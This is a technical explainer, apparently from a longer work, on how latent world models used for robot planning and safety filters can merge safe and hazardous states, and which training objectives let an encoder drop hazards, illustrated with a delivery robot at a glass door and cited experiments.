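# Planning and safety checks in learned latent spaces that cannot tell safe states from hazardous ones

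## How a plan or a safety check can pass in the model and mean nothing in the world

A world model is a learned model that predicts the results of an agent's actions. Roboticists use world models to let machines plan from camera images. Before the machine moves, a search procedure tries many action sequences inside the model and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. Because camera images are large and most of what they show is irrelevant to the task, many world models compress each observation into a much shorter list of numbers, called the latent state, and predict how each action changes it. Safety checks often use the latent state too.

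Compression discards information, and the usual training does not force the model to keep the information that safety depends on. If the model compresses a dangerous scene and a harmless one to the same latent state, a plan can look perfect in the model and injure someone when the robot carries it out. A mathematical proof about the model can likewise be correct without applying to the real system.

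### The parts of a latent world model

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built such a model for a simulated car that must avoid a round obstacle, and its parts are typical. The *encoder* turns an observation, here a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels plus the car's heading (about 49,000 numbers in all), into a latent state of 544 numbers. The *latent dynamics* predict the next latent state from the current one and an action. Both parts learned from 2,000 recorded drives with random steering.

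The *planner* searches for good actions. In the common goal-reaching form, which Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, set out, it encodes the current observation as $z_0$ and an image of the goal as $z_g$, and solves

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}} \|z_T - z_g\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad z_{t+1} = P(z_t, a_t),$$

where $P$ stands for the latent dynamics and $a_t$ for the action at step $t$. The real world enters this calculation through the two encodings. Everything after that is prediction. A widely used search, the cross-entropy method, samples a few hundred action sequences, keeps the small fraction with the lowest predicted cost, samples again around those, and repeats.

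A *safety classifier* scores a latent state as safe or unsafe. People label states or actions as safe or unsafe based on the real outcome, and the classifier learns to predict those labels from the latent state. It detects failures that have already happened, so Nakamura and colleagues also trained a safety value, which estimates whether failure has become unavoidable whatever the robot does next. In one simulated task, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. On a recording of a clumsy attempt, the safety value flagged the failure at step 14, when the neighbouring blocks began to tip, and the classifier flagged it at step 28, when they had fallen.

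The *safety filter* sits between the planner and the motors. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) divides it into a fallback policy that keeps the system safe, a monitor that checks whether a proposed action preserves safety, and an intervention scheme that overrides the action when the monitor rejects it. The filter of Nakamura and colleagues runs the proposed action through the latent dynamics for one step, looks up the safety value of the predicted latent state, and allows the action only if that value is above a threshold. They acknowledge that the robot can offer an assurance only "in its representation of the world".

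### Merged states and fibers

The latent state is $z = E(g(x))$, where $x$ is the true state of the world, $g$ is the sensor and $E$ is the encoder. The *fiber* of $z$ is the set of all true states that produce $z$. Two true states in the same fiber are *merged*, and a program given only the current latent state cannot tell them apart.

An encoder is meant to merge states that differ only in irrelevant details, such as the pattern of the carpet under a delivery robot. Merging becomes a problem when a fiber, the set of true states that share one latent state, contains two states where the same action is safe in one and hazardous in the other. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, call such a fiber contaminated and prove that no filter on the latent state can be right about both states. Any such filter is a function $r(z,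 u)$ of the latent state $z$ and the proposed action $u$. If two true states share $z$, then $r(z, u)$ has the same value for both, so the filter accepts both or refuses both and errs on one of them. This is true of a classifier, a safety value or a monitor of the model's prediction errors, however good the filter is and however large its network.

Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, give a case with ordinary physics. A cart on a track balances a pole, and safety means staying on the track, which reaches two metres to either side. Their encoder keeps the angle and angular speed of the pole and drops the position and speed of the cart. How the pole moves does not depend on where the cart is, so the model loses no accuracy by leaving the cart out. They then start two runs with the pole at the same slight tilt. In one the cart stands still at the centre; in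 the other it is 1.5 metres off centre and already moving outwards. The latent histories of the two runs are identical, and so are the forces that the controller applies, yet one cart leaves the track after 1.8 seconds and the other after 9.0 seconds at the opposite end. For some seven seconds one cart is safe and the other is not, and no number in the latent state differs between them. Remembering past latent states would not help here, because the past is the same too. (How far true safety can drop across a fiber is the fiber defect, a quantity that matters for anyone who wants to carry a proof over to the real system.)

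### A robot, a glass door and a person

The same thing can happen in an example simple enough to work out by hand. A delivery robot brings parcels from a corridor to an office. It can drive through a glass door, which earns a reward of 1, or take a longer route, which earns 0.8. On one trip in ten, a person stands behind the door. The camera captures the person through the glass, but the encoder keeps only the robot's position, so the latent state is one of four places: corridor, doorway, detour or office. The designers reward deliveries but include no penalty for hitting people. If the robot hits someone, it pushes past and still delivers its parcel.

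The model's predictions match what happens. It predicts a reward of 1 for taking the door, and the robot earns 1 whether or not it hits anyone. It also correctly predicts that the robot will be in the doorway and then in the office. The reward error and the next-latent error are both exactly zero, on the training data and on any number of new trips. The planner compares the predicted reward of 1 for the door with 0.8 for the alternative and takes the door every time, even when a person is standing in full view of the camera.

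*Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) states that if a latent state suffices to predict the expected reward and the distribution of the next latent state for every history and action, it also suffices to predict the best return the agent can reach with each action. So a planner using the robot's merged latent state chooses as well as one with a full view of the scene, as long as reward is the measure. The result does not cover harm that the reward leaves out. Accurate prediction of the next latent state guarantees even less on its own, since an encoder that outputs the same constant for every input also satisfies that condition.

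The errors are zero only because a collision changes neither the next latent nor the reward. If a collision stopped the robot in the doorway, the next-latent error would show up on one trip in ten. If the designers subtracted a penalty $c$ from the reward for each collision, the merged model could at best predict the door's average reward, $1 - 0.1c$, which would be wrong on every trip. An encoder that kept the person in the latent would then have a lower training loss, which is an advantage of writing the harm into the reward. But as long as the encoder merges the states with and without the person, the planner takes the door on every trip if $c$ is below 2 and on no trip if $c$ is above 2.

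### False assurance and over-refusal

We can also train a safety classifier for the doorway on labels that record whether each passage ended in a collision. The classifier receives the same latent state every time, so it can give only one score $p$. If one label in ten marks a collision, the usual training loss, $-(0.1 \ln p + 0.9 \ln(1-p))$, is smallest at $p = 0.1$. More data or a larger network would only bring the score closer to 0.1.

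Suppose the designers count a state as unsafe when its score exceeds 0.5. A verifier can check all four latent states, find no score above 0.1, and correctly prove that no reachable latent state is unsafe. Over 20 trips, the chance of at least one collision is still $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%.

If they instead lower the threshold to 0.05, the filter treats the doorway as unsafe on every trip and sends the robot round, so the robot gives up nine harmless passages for each collision it avoids. No threshold in between does better, because the score never varies. Refusing at random prevents only some of the collisions and still blocks an average of nine safe passages for each one prevented.

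| Check | Passages per 100 trips | Collisions | Safe passages refused | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged latent state, threshold 0.5 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Merged latent state, threshold 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 0.80 |
| Latent state that keeps the person | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |

A check is *empty* if its verdict carries no information about the real danger. Each of the two thresholds produces one kind of empty check. A check gives *false assurance* if it passes regardless of the danger, and *over-refuses* if it certifies or permits almost nothing. Over-refusal is less alarming, and a designer may reasonably prefer it, but a locked door would do the same job as a filter that refuses every passage, without a camera or a model.

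Over-refusal occurs on real hardware. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy had a robot arm tilt an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, with a filter meant to prevent spills. They built one filter using only camera images and another that added a touch sensor in the gripper, and set each threshold on 50 recorded spills so that the filter would let through about 12% of them. With a full bottle, each filter let the arm pour in 14% of the trials. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the filter with touch allowed it in 60% of the trials and the camera-only filter in 18%. Both filters kept spills near the target rate, but the camera-only filter did so by refusing most pours, including harmless ones.

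Tightening a threshold can also make a system only slightly safer while stopping it from finishing most of its tasks. In the block-lifting task, Nakamura and colleagues compared their filter with an older method that estimates the risk of each action. When they lowered the older method's risk threshold from 0.1 to 0.05, the share of runs with a toppled block fell from 28% to 22%, but the share that ended with the task unfinished rose from 4% to 70%.

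### Where the hazard gets lost

Information about a hazard passes from the sensor through the encoder and the latent dynamics to the safety check, and it can be lost at any of these stages. Identifying the stage matters because a fix at one usually doesn't correct a loss at another.

Sometimes the sensor never registers the hazard. A camera cannot see a person behind a wooden door, so no encoder can put that person into the latent state. Kim and colleagues tested this problem with an arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. A filter with an infrared camera lifted the pan in all 20 trials. A filter with an ordinary camera, which gives little sign of temperature, failed to lift it in 85% of trials. What the robot could observe at the time does not fully explain those failures. When they trained the world model to reconstruct infrared images from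 ordinary ones, the resulting filter lifted the pan every time with only the ordinary camera at run time, but it stepped in earlier and at more variable temperatures. The extra training apparently taught the filter to lift the pan but could not teach it when to do so. Testing whether the sensors register the hazard at all can catch this kind of loss and should happen before anyone builds a filter, though fully fixing the problem takes another sensor.

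In the glass door example, the encoder drops information that the sensor registered. Mootz and colleagues reproduced this failure in a simulated maze, where a planner steers a ball to a goal with a block in the way. The block is visible in the camera images but does not appear in the readings of the ball's position and speed. They prepared 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same action hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. A filter on the planner's latent state gave the same result for both scenes in every pair. It rejected the action in both scenes of 484 pairs (over-refusal) and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116 (false assurance). When they trained a different encoder on safety labels from the same images, a filter could tell the two scenes apart in 86% of the pairs, so the images did contain the information about the block.

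The failing filter accepted 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused. Because these were only a small part of all hazards, its overall error rate was still 1.8%, close to its target of 2%, and did not reveal the failure. Anyone who relies on such a filter needs a separate error rate for each kind of hazard.

Two steps address the problem of an encoder discarding information about hazards. The first is to work out in advance which hazards the training objective lets the encoder drop, since Toso and colleagues prove that a standard training loss can reach its minimum while the encoder discards every direction in which the system is unstable. The second is to choose where safety labels enter the model, so that dropping a hazard increases the training loss.

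Even if the latent state keeps the person, the latent dynamics may wrongly predict that people always step aside. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured how such prediction errors affect planning on a task where an agent has to get through a door in a wall. They ran the cross-entropy method on a published world model and carried out its plan after every round of the search. The success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds and fell to 0.39 after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. The longer search had found action sequences that the model predicted would succeed but that failed when executed. They call such plans adversarial.

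Safety filters inherit the same errors. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, point out that an optimistic world model predicts harmless outcomes for unsafe actions, which makes the safety value overconfident and delays the intervention. In their simulation, a car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data, and existing latent filters reacted too weakly to prevent a collision. Some planning methods address this problem by keeping the search away from the model's errors. For filters and safety proofs, the remedy is a safety margin that grows with the latent-model error, the gap between how the latent state actually moves and how the model predicts it will move.

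A model can mispredict because it lacks a sensor. In 50 trials with a full bottle of rice, the camera-only model of Kim and colleagues predicted a spill probability below 0.2 for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. The model with touch made that mistake once. An opaque bottle looks the same full or empty, so more training on camera images would hardly have helped. It therefore makes sense to test whether the sensors can distinguish safe states from hazardous ones before trying to repair the dynamics.

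In the remaining case, the latent state represents the hazard but the check fails to detect it. The robot's latent state might include the person while the labels for its classifier record only broken glass, or the classifier might be poor. In the maze, Mootz and colleagues trained the same small classifier on the full simulator state, which includes the exact position of the block. Calibrated to miss 2% of hazards, it refused 25.9% of the safe actions, compared with 16.1% on the latent state from the label-trained encoder. The full simulator state keeps all states distinct, so the extra refusals came from the classifier. The block-lifting task also fits this pattern. The risk estimate left 70% of runs unfinished at its stricter setting. The filter of Nakamura and colleagues used the same world model and failure classifier but left no runs unfinished, and a block toppled in 20% of them.

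A safety filter can accept hazards or refuse too much either because the latent state has lost the information that identifies a hazard or because the filter fails to use it. Testing whether the latent state contains that information distinguishes the two cases. If it does, the world model can stay as it is, but the filter needs a better classifier or safety value and a calibrated threshold.

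## Working out which hazards a training objective lets the encoder drop

A designer can work out before training which hazards the objective lets an encoder drop. Suppose the encoder gives the same latent state to two scenes that differ only in the hazard, such as the delivery robot's corridor with and without a person behind the glass door. If the training loss can still reach its minimum, the objective lets the encoder drop the hazard, though the encoder may still keep it by luck or because the latent state has spare capacity. If merging the scenes raises the lowest achievable loss, the encoder must keep them apart when training reaches the minimum, which requires a large enough latent state and data in which the hazard occurs.

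Which hazards an encoder can drop depends on its training loss. *StarWM* (2026) says that in models that filter out clutter, what counts as relevant "depends on the chosen objective".

### Reward and value prediction

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to collect reward by trial and error, studied merged states long before latent world models existed. They call a rule for merging states a *state abstraction*, and Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, brought the various rules into one theory. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of an agent whose actions move it between states and earn rewards.)

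One rule merges two states if every action has the same optimal value in both. An action's optimal value is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. A looser rule merges two states if they share the same best action. An encoder that follows the looser rule can still represent the best behaviour, but Li and colleagues proved that an agent working from the merged states may fail to learn it. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) therefore use the stricter rule as their test in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* Under the stricter rule, the standard Q-learning algorithm does converge to the best behaviour.

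The two rules can treat the person behind the glass door differently, depending on the penalty $c$ for a collision. Going through the door is worth 1 when nobody is there and $1 - c$ when somebody is, and the detour is worth 0.8 either way. If $c$ is zero, both rules merge the two scenes. Any positive $c$ makes the values differ, so the stricter rule separates them. The looser rule separates them only when $c$ exceeds 0.2, because below that the reward-maximising robot takes the door even when it will hit the person.

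Even when value prediction favors keeping a hazard, the incentive can be tiny. For the merged scenes, predicting the average reward leaves a mean squared error of $0.1 \times 0.9 \times c^2 = 0.09c^2$, which is the most the encoder can remove by keeping the person. If a person appears on one trip in 10,000 instead of one in ten, that reduction falls to about $0.0001c^2$, and the penalty has to be 30 times as large to restore it. Keeping a rare hazard with a modest penalty therefore competes with every small improvement the encoder could make elsewhere.

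Predicting only the current state's reward is a weaker requirement still. The reward in the corridor is zero whether or not someone is behind the door, and the penalty comes only in the doorway, when the robot hits the person. The encoder can therefore encode the two scenes identically in the corridor, where the robot could still take the detour, and has to distinguish them only after the collision.

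Similar freedom exists in the latent dynamics. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the Bellman operator,

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\right],$$

which is the expected reward for one step from state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions), plus the value $v$ of the next state $s'$, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ below 1. They call two models *value equivalent*, for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions $v$, if the operator gives the same results in both. Suppose every function in the set depends only on whether the robot is in the corridor, doorway, detour or office. Then two models that agree about the rewards and the robot's movements are value equivalent, even if one predicts a person in the doorway on every trip and the other never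 does.

Grimm and colleagues defend this by arguing that a model with limited capacity should not use it on details that planning never needs. They prove that maximum-likelihood training can miss a value-equivalent model even when the model class contains one. They also argue that value equivalence explains the success of systems such as MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. A follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), also describes the ability to ignore whatever is unrelated to the task as an advantage of such models.

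As the sets of policies and functions grow, fewer models remain value equivalent to the real environment, until only a perfect model is left. A designer can therefore add a function that equals −1 wherever the robot touches a person and 0 elsewhere, which rules out every model that gets the chance of a collision wrong under one of the chosen policies. This doesn't help if all those policies take the detour.

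### Pixel reconstruction

Many world models include a decoder, a network trained to reconstruct the camera image from the latent state. DreamerV3, which *StarWM* uses as its representative example, is trained to predict the image, the reward and whether the episode continues. Predicting continuation can help with safety because, if a collision ends the episode, training pushes the encoder to keep information about the person, much as a collision penalty would.

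Training the model to reconstruct the camera image seems like a general way to keep hazards in the latent state, because the model cannot redraw a person the encoder has dropped. If the reconstruction were perfect, the latent state would hold everything in the image. Rakelly and colleagues conjecture that, for models of this family, a solution with zero reconstruction error would be sufficient for control, but other solutions may not be.

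In practice, a latent state of a few hundred numbers cannot reproduce every pixel, so the encoder drops whatever reduces the image error least. How much an object reduces the error depends on its size and contrast, not on how dangerous it is. For example, a small puddle might cover 25 pixels of a 128 by 128 image. If leaving it out adds one unit of squared error per pixel, the total is 25 units. A shifting pattern of light might cover half the image, or 8,192 pixels. If the decoder draws the light with errors a tenth as large, they add 0.01 units per pixel, or about 82 units in total. An encoder with room for only one of them therefore lowers its loss more by perfecting the light. If the puddle appears on only one trip in ten, leaving it out adds an average of 2.5 units.

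*Policy-shaped prediction* (2024) tested models on scenes with complicated but predictable backgrounds and found that the models learned "excellent reproductions of the distracting background". *Make the Pertinent Salient* (2024) argues that reconstruction gives a rich training signal, but only while irrelevant information does not drown out the part that matters. It proposes filtering the target images so that mostly task-relevant content remains. The filter has to keep hazards in those images, because reconstruction does not train the encoder to represent a person whom the filter has removed.

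### Next-latent prediction with an anti-collapse term

Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) have no decoder. They encode the current observation, predict the next latent state, and train the prediction to match the encoding of the next observation. An added *anti-collapse* term keeps the encoder from outputting a constant. One such term, SIGReg, pushes the latent states across the training data towards a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with the same spread in every direction, which a constant output cannot match. But this target is the same whichever facts about the world the latent states represent.

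A system of two variables shows how much room this leaves. Let $u$ and $s$ respond to a single action $a$ as follows:

$$u_{t+1} = 1.2\,u_t + a_t, \qquad s_{t+1} = 0.5\,s_t + a_t.$$

Without any action, $s$ halves at each step and $u$ grows by a fifth. Suppose the latent state is a single number and the encoder outputs $s$, rescaled to have variance 1. The next value of $s$ depends only on $s$ and the action, so the prediction is exact for every state and action. If $s$ has a Gaussian distribution in the training data, the SIGReg term is also at its minimum. The total loss is then as low as possible, even though the latent state contains no information about $u$.

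The system starts at $s = 0$ and $u = 0.01$, and the goal is to bring both to zero. The latent state already matches the goal, so doing nothing has a predicted cost of zero. With no action, $u$ reaches 0.95 after 25 steps and about 91 after 50, while the prediction error stays at zero.

A better controller would not help. A second run that starts at $u = -0.01$ has the same latent history as the first, like the two cart runs, so any deterministic controller applies the same actions in both. The difference between the two runs therefore grows from 0.02 to about 182, and at least one ends 91 or more away from zero.

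Toso and colleagues prove the general version for linear systems $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Ba_t$, where the latent state is a linear function $Fx_t$ of the true state (plus a constant). They assume that a controller with full access to the state could stabilize the system. An unstable direction is a nonzero vector $v$ with $Av = \lambda v$ and $|\lambda| \geq 1$, so a disturbance along it grows or persists. By their Lemma 1, a controller using only past and present latent states can stabilize the system if and only if $Fv \neq 0$ for every unstable direction $v$. The "only if" part follows from the two-run argument above. For the "if" part, they build an estimator that reconstructs the missing parts of the state from the latent history. This works because any disturbance that doesn't affect the latent history decays to zero without control.

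Lemma 2 states that for some unstable systems and training data, the prediction loss and SIGReg both reach their minimum while the encoder drops every unstable direction. The proof generalises the example by splitting the state into unstable and stable parts and letting the encoder keep only the stable part, which evolves independently of the unstable one. The same construction covers hazards unrelated to instability, because a next-latent loss lets the encoder drop any variable that isn't needed to predict the future of the remaining ones. Whether a person is behind the door is such a variable, as long as the robot pushes past and keeps moving.

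The lemma shows that this can happen but not how often, so Toso and colleagues also trained a linear model with a single-number latent state on a system with two directions. At each step, disturbances were multiplied by 1.25 along one direction and by 0.85 along the other. The recordings lasted five steps and started with a spread of 0.01 along the unstable direction and 0.3 along the stable one. They chose these values because a policy that avoids failure mostly stays near the balance point and rarely visits the large deviations that would expose an instability. The model trained with SIGReg learned a badly misaligned direction, and the controller built on it failed. When they replaced the factor 1.25 with 0.25, the standard loss was good enough, because whatever the latent state missed shrank on its own. Careful data collection, which is desirable around a dangerous machine, therefore makes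 this loss more likely to discard information about the hazard.

One earlier theorem seems to contradict all this. Rakelly and colleagues prove that an encoder is sufficient for every possible reward function if it maximises the forward information,

$$H(z') - H(z' \mid z, a),$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the current and next latent states, $a$ is the action and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The second term is small when the next latent state is easy to predict. The first grows with the amount of information the latent state contains, so maximising the difference rewards an encoder for every additional fact it can predict. On trips through the glass door, keeping the person adds about 0.47 bits, which is the entropy of an event with a probability of one in ten. A JEPA loss with SIGReg and a latent state of fixed size has no comparable reward. The theorem also assumes that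 the latent state is large enough to hold everything predictable and that the data reach every state. Toso's lemmas concern a latent state with fewer numbers than the true state, where the encoder has to leave something out. An engineer can rely on the forward-information result only if the latent state is not short of space, which is hard to establish for camera images.

Next-latent prediction also favours whatever changes slowly. *JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026) explains that backgrounds and lighting are easy to predict because they hardly change between steps, so an encoder can keep the prediction loss low by encoding them. In its experiments, a planner built on the frozen image encoder DINOv2 failed to reach its goal in a simple maze when the background of the test images changed.

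### Inverse dynamics

Designers can train the model to predict which action led from one latent state to the next, rather than the outcome of an action. This *inverse-dynamics* loss prevents total collapse, because a constant latent state contains no information about the action.

*Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) used it as the only anti-collapse term. On a simulated task of moving a cube with a robot arm, planning succeeded in 84% of trials, compared with 59% for the same model with SIGReg. On three simpler tasks, the two performed about equally.

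Ivashkov and colleagues also examined what the encoder keeps, using small images of coloured dots. When the action moved one dot while a second wandered at random, the latent state had two significant dimensions, which matched the position of the controlled dot, and it encoded nothing about the other. The wandering dot does not help to identify the action, and because its next position is unpredictable, encoding it would only raise the prediction loss. In a separate task with a block that the agent could push, a small network recovered the block's position almost perfectly from the latent state. They acknowledge that the encoder may discard information that later tasks need, and call this "a feature rather than a bug".

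An inverse-dynamics objective lets the encoder drop things the agent cannot influence, which is often a problem for safety. Rakelly and colleagues tested this with an agent that moves a paddle to catch falling fruit but has no influence on the fruit. They trained the encoders on 50,000 random transitions and then froze them. With an inverse-dynamics encoder, the agent learned more slowly and ended with a lower score, and a network trained to read the fruit's position from the latent state made large errors. Adding a background of random coloured circles widened the gap. The paper compares the fruit to a traffic light, whose colour a waiting car cannot control. The encoder may drop the colour, and the car may then drive through a red light. The paper also proves that adding prediction of the current reward does not guarantee that the encoder keeps what the agent needs to act well, because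 two states can have the same reward now and need different actions next.

The encoder might still keep people and traffic lights if the policy that collected the data reacted to them. Ivashkov and colleagues list as a weakness that an encoder may pick up things the policy reacted to but could not control, because they help to predict the action. Training on recordings of drivers who brake for pedestrians would therefore push the encoder somewhat toward keeping pedestrians, whereas training on random steering would not. The strength of this push depends on whether the car's own motion already reveals the braking.

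Adding a one-step inverse dynamics loss also doesn't force the encoder to keep $u$. In the two-variable system, $a_t = s_{t+1} - 0.5\,s_t$, so every action can be recovered exactly from $s$ alone. The combined loss therefore still reaches its minimum when the encoder drops $u$.

Toso and colleagues therefore extend the loss over several steps. Their *endpoint inverse-dynamics* loss gives a decoder $D$ only the first and last latent states of a window of $H$ steps and trains it to recover all the actions in between:

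$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\left\| D(z_t, z_{t+H})_k - a_{t+k}\right\|^2\right].$$

Suppose the window has two steps. In the example, a push of 2 followed by no push leads to the same final $s$ as no push followed by a push of 1. Starting from zero, the final $u$ is 2.4 for the first sequence and 1 for the second, so a decoder needs $u$ to tell them apart.

Their Theorem 1 generalizes this to linear systems. If the actions in the data vary enough and the decoder (also linear, plus a constant) recovers them exactly, then the encoder keeps every direction that actions can produce within $H$ steps, including any unstable ones. For a fixed starting state, the final latent state varies only with the actions, so exact recovery means that different action sequences must lead to different final latent states. If the encoder dropped a direction that some sequence of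 actions could produce, adding that sequence to another would change the actions but not the final latent state, and the decoder could not recover them.

Exact recovery requires a latent state of at least $mH$ numbers, where $m$ is the number of action variables. In the two-variable example, a two-step window needs two numbers, as many as the system itself has, so the guarantee allows no compression. Toso and colleagues accept that in practice the loss does not reach zero and instead biases the encoder towards keeping what the actions influence. A second theorem gives reason to expect this bias to favour unstable directions as the window grows. In the example, a push of 1 has faded to 0.002 in $s$ after nine further steps but has grown to 5.2 in $u$. With even a little noise, the early pushes are detectable only in $u$.

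#### CartPole and Walker2D

The endpoint loss was tested on CartPole, a simulated cart that has to balance a pole, with a nonlinear encoder trained on images and direct measurements of the cart and pole. A linear feedback controller was computed in each trained model's latent space and run for 300 steps from each of ten starting positions. The controller succeeded every time when the model was trained with prediction and the endpoint loss, but never when it was trained with prediction and SIGReg.

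| Training loss (one-step prediction plus) | Latent linear controller | Cross-entropy search | Gradient-based search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGReg | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| Endpoint inverse dynamics | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The jump from 0% to 100% gives little evidence that the standard loss erased a hazard, because the cross-entropy search, which replanned after every step, balanced the pole in all ten trials without the new loss. No planner could have done that if the encoder had erased the unstable direction. The model trained with SIGReg evidently kept enough information to balance the pole, but represented it in a way that gave a poor linear approximation near the upright position. CartPole therefore supports the claim that action recovery improves the local geometry of the latent space.

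Results on Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot, are better evidence that the choice of loss matters to a sampling planner. A variant of the cross-entropy search moved the robot 14.4 metres on average when it planned with the true simulator, 9.2 metres with the endpoint-loss model, and less than a metre with either of two models trained with SIGReg. However, the robot's torso finished at an average height of 0.92 metres with the endpoint-loss model and 1.21 metres with the true simulator, which suggests that some runs ended in a crouch or a fall. Each average is over ten trials.

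The loss also cannot recover information that an earlier stage has discarded. Many teams train only a small network on top of a frozen image encoder. With a frozen iBOT encoder, adding the endpoint loss to multi-step prediction gave a linear controller that succeeded in every CartPole trial, but no combination of losses produced a working linear controller with DINOv2. DINOv2 was also very sensitive near the balance point, where its latent state moved 22 to 26 times as far as the physical state, while iBOT's moved about as far as the physical state. Anyone who starts from a pretrained encoder has to examine how it was trained as well as the loss they add.

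#### What actions cannot reach

Endpoint inverse dynamics makes the encoder keep differences that the agent's own actions can produce. The delivery robot cannot choose where a bystander stands, so the encoder may give two scenes that differ only in the bystander's position the same latent state, however long the window. The same holds for an obstacle bolted to the floor. If the obstacle is in the same place in every recording, the latent dynamics can learn that the robot stops there, and the latent state only needs the robot's position. If the obstacle's place varies from scene to scene, the latent state has to record it, but the loss gives the encoder little reason to do so. The maze planner of Mootz and colleagues lost the block this way, although its training included inverse dynamics.

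### Bisimulation and deliberate discarding

Two states are *bisimilar* if they give the same reward and lead to the same distribution of next states, where bisimilar next states count as the same. Toso, Shadunts and colleagues use a graded version of this idea that measures how far apart two states are under a given policy:

$$d_\pi(z, z') = \left|r_\pi(z) - r_\pi(z')\right| + \gamma\, W_1\!\left(P_\pi(\cdot \mid z), P_\pi(\cdot \mid z')\right).$$

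Here $r_\pi$ is the expected reward under the policy, $P_\pi$ is the distribution of the next state, and the Wasserstein distance $W_1$ is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. A bisimulation loss trains the encoder to place states at these distances from each other, so states at distance zero get the same encoding.

If the reward contains no collision penalty, a scene with a person behind the door is at distance zero from one with an empty doorway. Adding a penalty separates the two scenes if the policy uses the door. If the data come from a cautious policy that always takes the detour, both scenes have a reward of 0.8 and lead to the same next state. Their distance is then zero whatever the penalty, because a metric that averages over a policy's actions leaves out the harm that other actions would do. The planner may still consider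 going through the door.

*JEPA-Bisim* drops the reward term so that the model can learn from recordings without rewards, and compares only how states evolve. Mapping every state to one point would satisfy that comparison perfectly, so a variance term keeps the latent states spread out. Since the largest variations in pretrained image features tend to follow background and layout, this term is designed to preserve variation in the other directions. The resulting latent states are up to ten times smaller than those of the comparison model, and planning in a maze and a pushing task held up better under new backgrounds and moving distractors. But a person standing still in the distance also looks like a slowly changing part of the background, and without a reward or a safety label, the loss has no term that treats the person differently.

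Other methods discard information by design. *Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) sorts everything in a scene by whether the agent can control it and whether it bears on the reward, and defines useful information as what is both controllable and reward-relevant. Taken literally, that definition excludes a pedestrian, which the agent can't control, even when hitting one lowers the reward. In one test, however, the signal part of the latent state contained the target's position as well as the robot's, presumably because the reward depended on the two together. A collision penalty also depends on two positions at once, so it might keep the pedestrian in the latent state in the same way.

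These methods can treat a hazard as a distraction. *INFOrmation Prioritization through EmPOWERment in Visual Model-Based RL* (2022), which trains agents to ignore distractors, gives "other cars in a driving scenario" as an example of things that look controllable but are not. Ignoring such things is harmless in a benchmark about moving a simulated robot, but they are most of what a car's safety filter has to watch.

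Some designs separate the uncontrollable part instead of deleting it. Iso-Dream, a method by Pan, Zhu and colleagues motivated by autonomous driving, models controllable and uncontrollable changes in separate branches. *CF-JEPA* (2026) uses an inverse-dynamics loss to divide the latent state into a controllable and an uncontrollable part, and reports better robustness than with the plain inverse-dynamics loss. A safety check could read the uncontrollable part even if the planner does not. Even with this separation, whether the uncontrollable part represents a particular pedestrian depends on the other terms in the loss.

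### The objectives side by side

Real models combine several loss terms. If one encoder can minimise all of them at once, it has to keep everything that any one of them requires. A combination can also require information that none of its terms requires alone, as with the pairing of reward and next-latent prediction that Ni and colleagues studied. When the terms compete for space in a short latent state, their weights determine what the encoder drops. Unless noted otherwise, the last column assumes the robot that pushes past the person without slowing down and the reward with no collision penalty.

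| Objective | The encoder must keep | It may drop | Person behind the glass door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of the current state | Whatever changes the reward now | Harm outside the reward, and signs of harm to come | May vanish. With a penalty, kept only from the doorway on |
| Value of each action | Whatever changes the total reward an action can earn | Harm outside the reward | May vanish. Kept if collisions cost reward |
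| Pixel reconstruction | Everything visible, if the error reaches zero | Small, faint or rare objects when the latent state is short | Kept if there is room |
| Next latent state with SIGReg | Enough variation to fill the latent state, and whatever that variation needs to predict itself | Any other variable, including unstable ones | May vanish. Kept if a collision alters predicted motion |
| Maximum forward information | Everything predictable, if there is room | Pure noise | Kept |
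| One-step inverse dynamics | Whatever reveals the last action | What the agent cannot move, and some unstable variables | May vanish |
| Endpoint inverse dynamics | What actions can change within the window, if recovery is exact | What the agent cannot move | May vanish |
| Bisimulation with reward | Differences in reward or later states under the policy | Harm outside the reward, or harm the policy never risks | May vanish. Kept if collisions cost reward and the policy uses the door |
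| Bisimulation without reward | Differences in how states evolve, as far as the variance term preserves them | Backgrounds, distractors and anything that resembles them | May vanish |

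## Testing whether the sensors and the latent state carry the hazard

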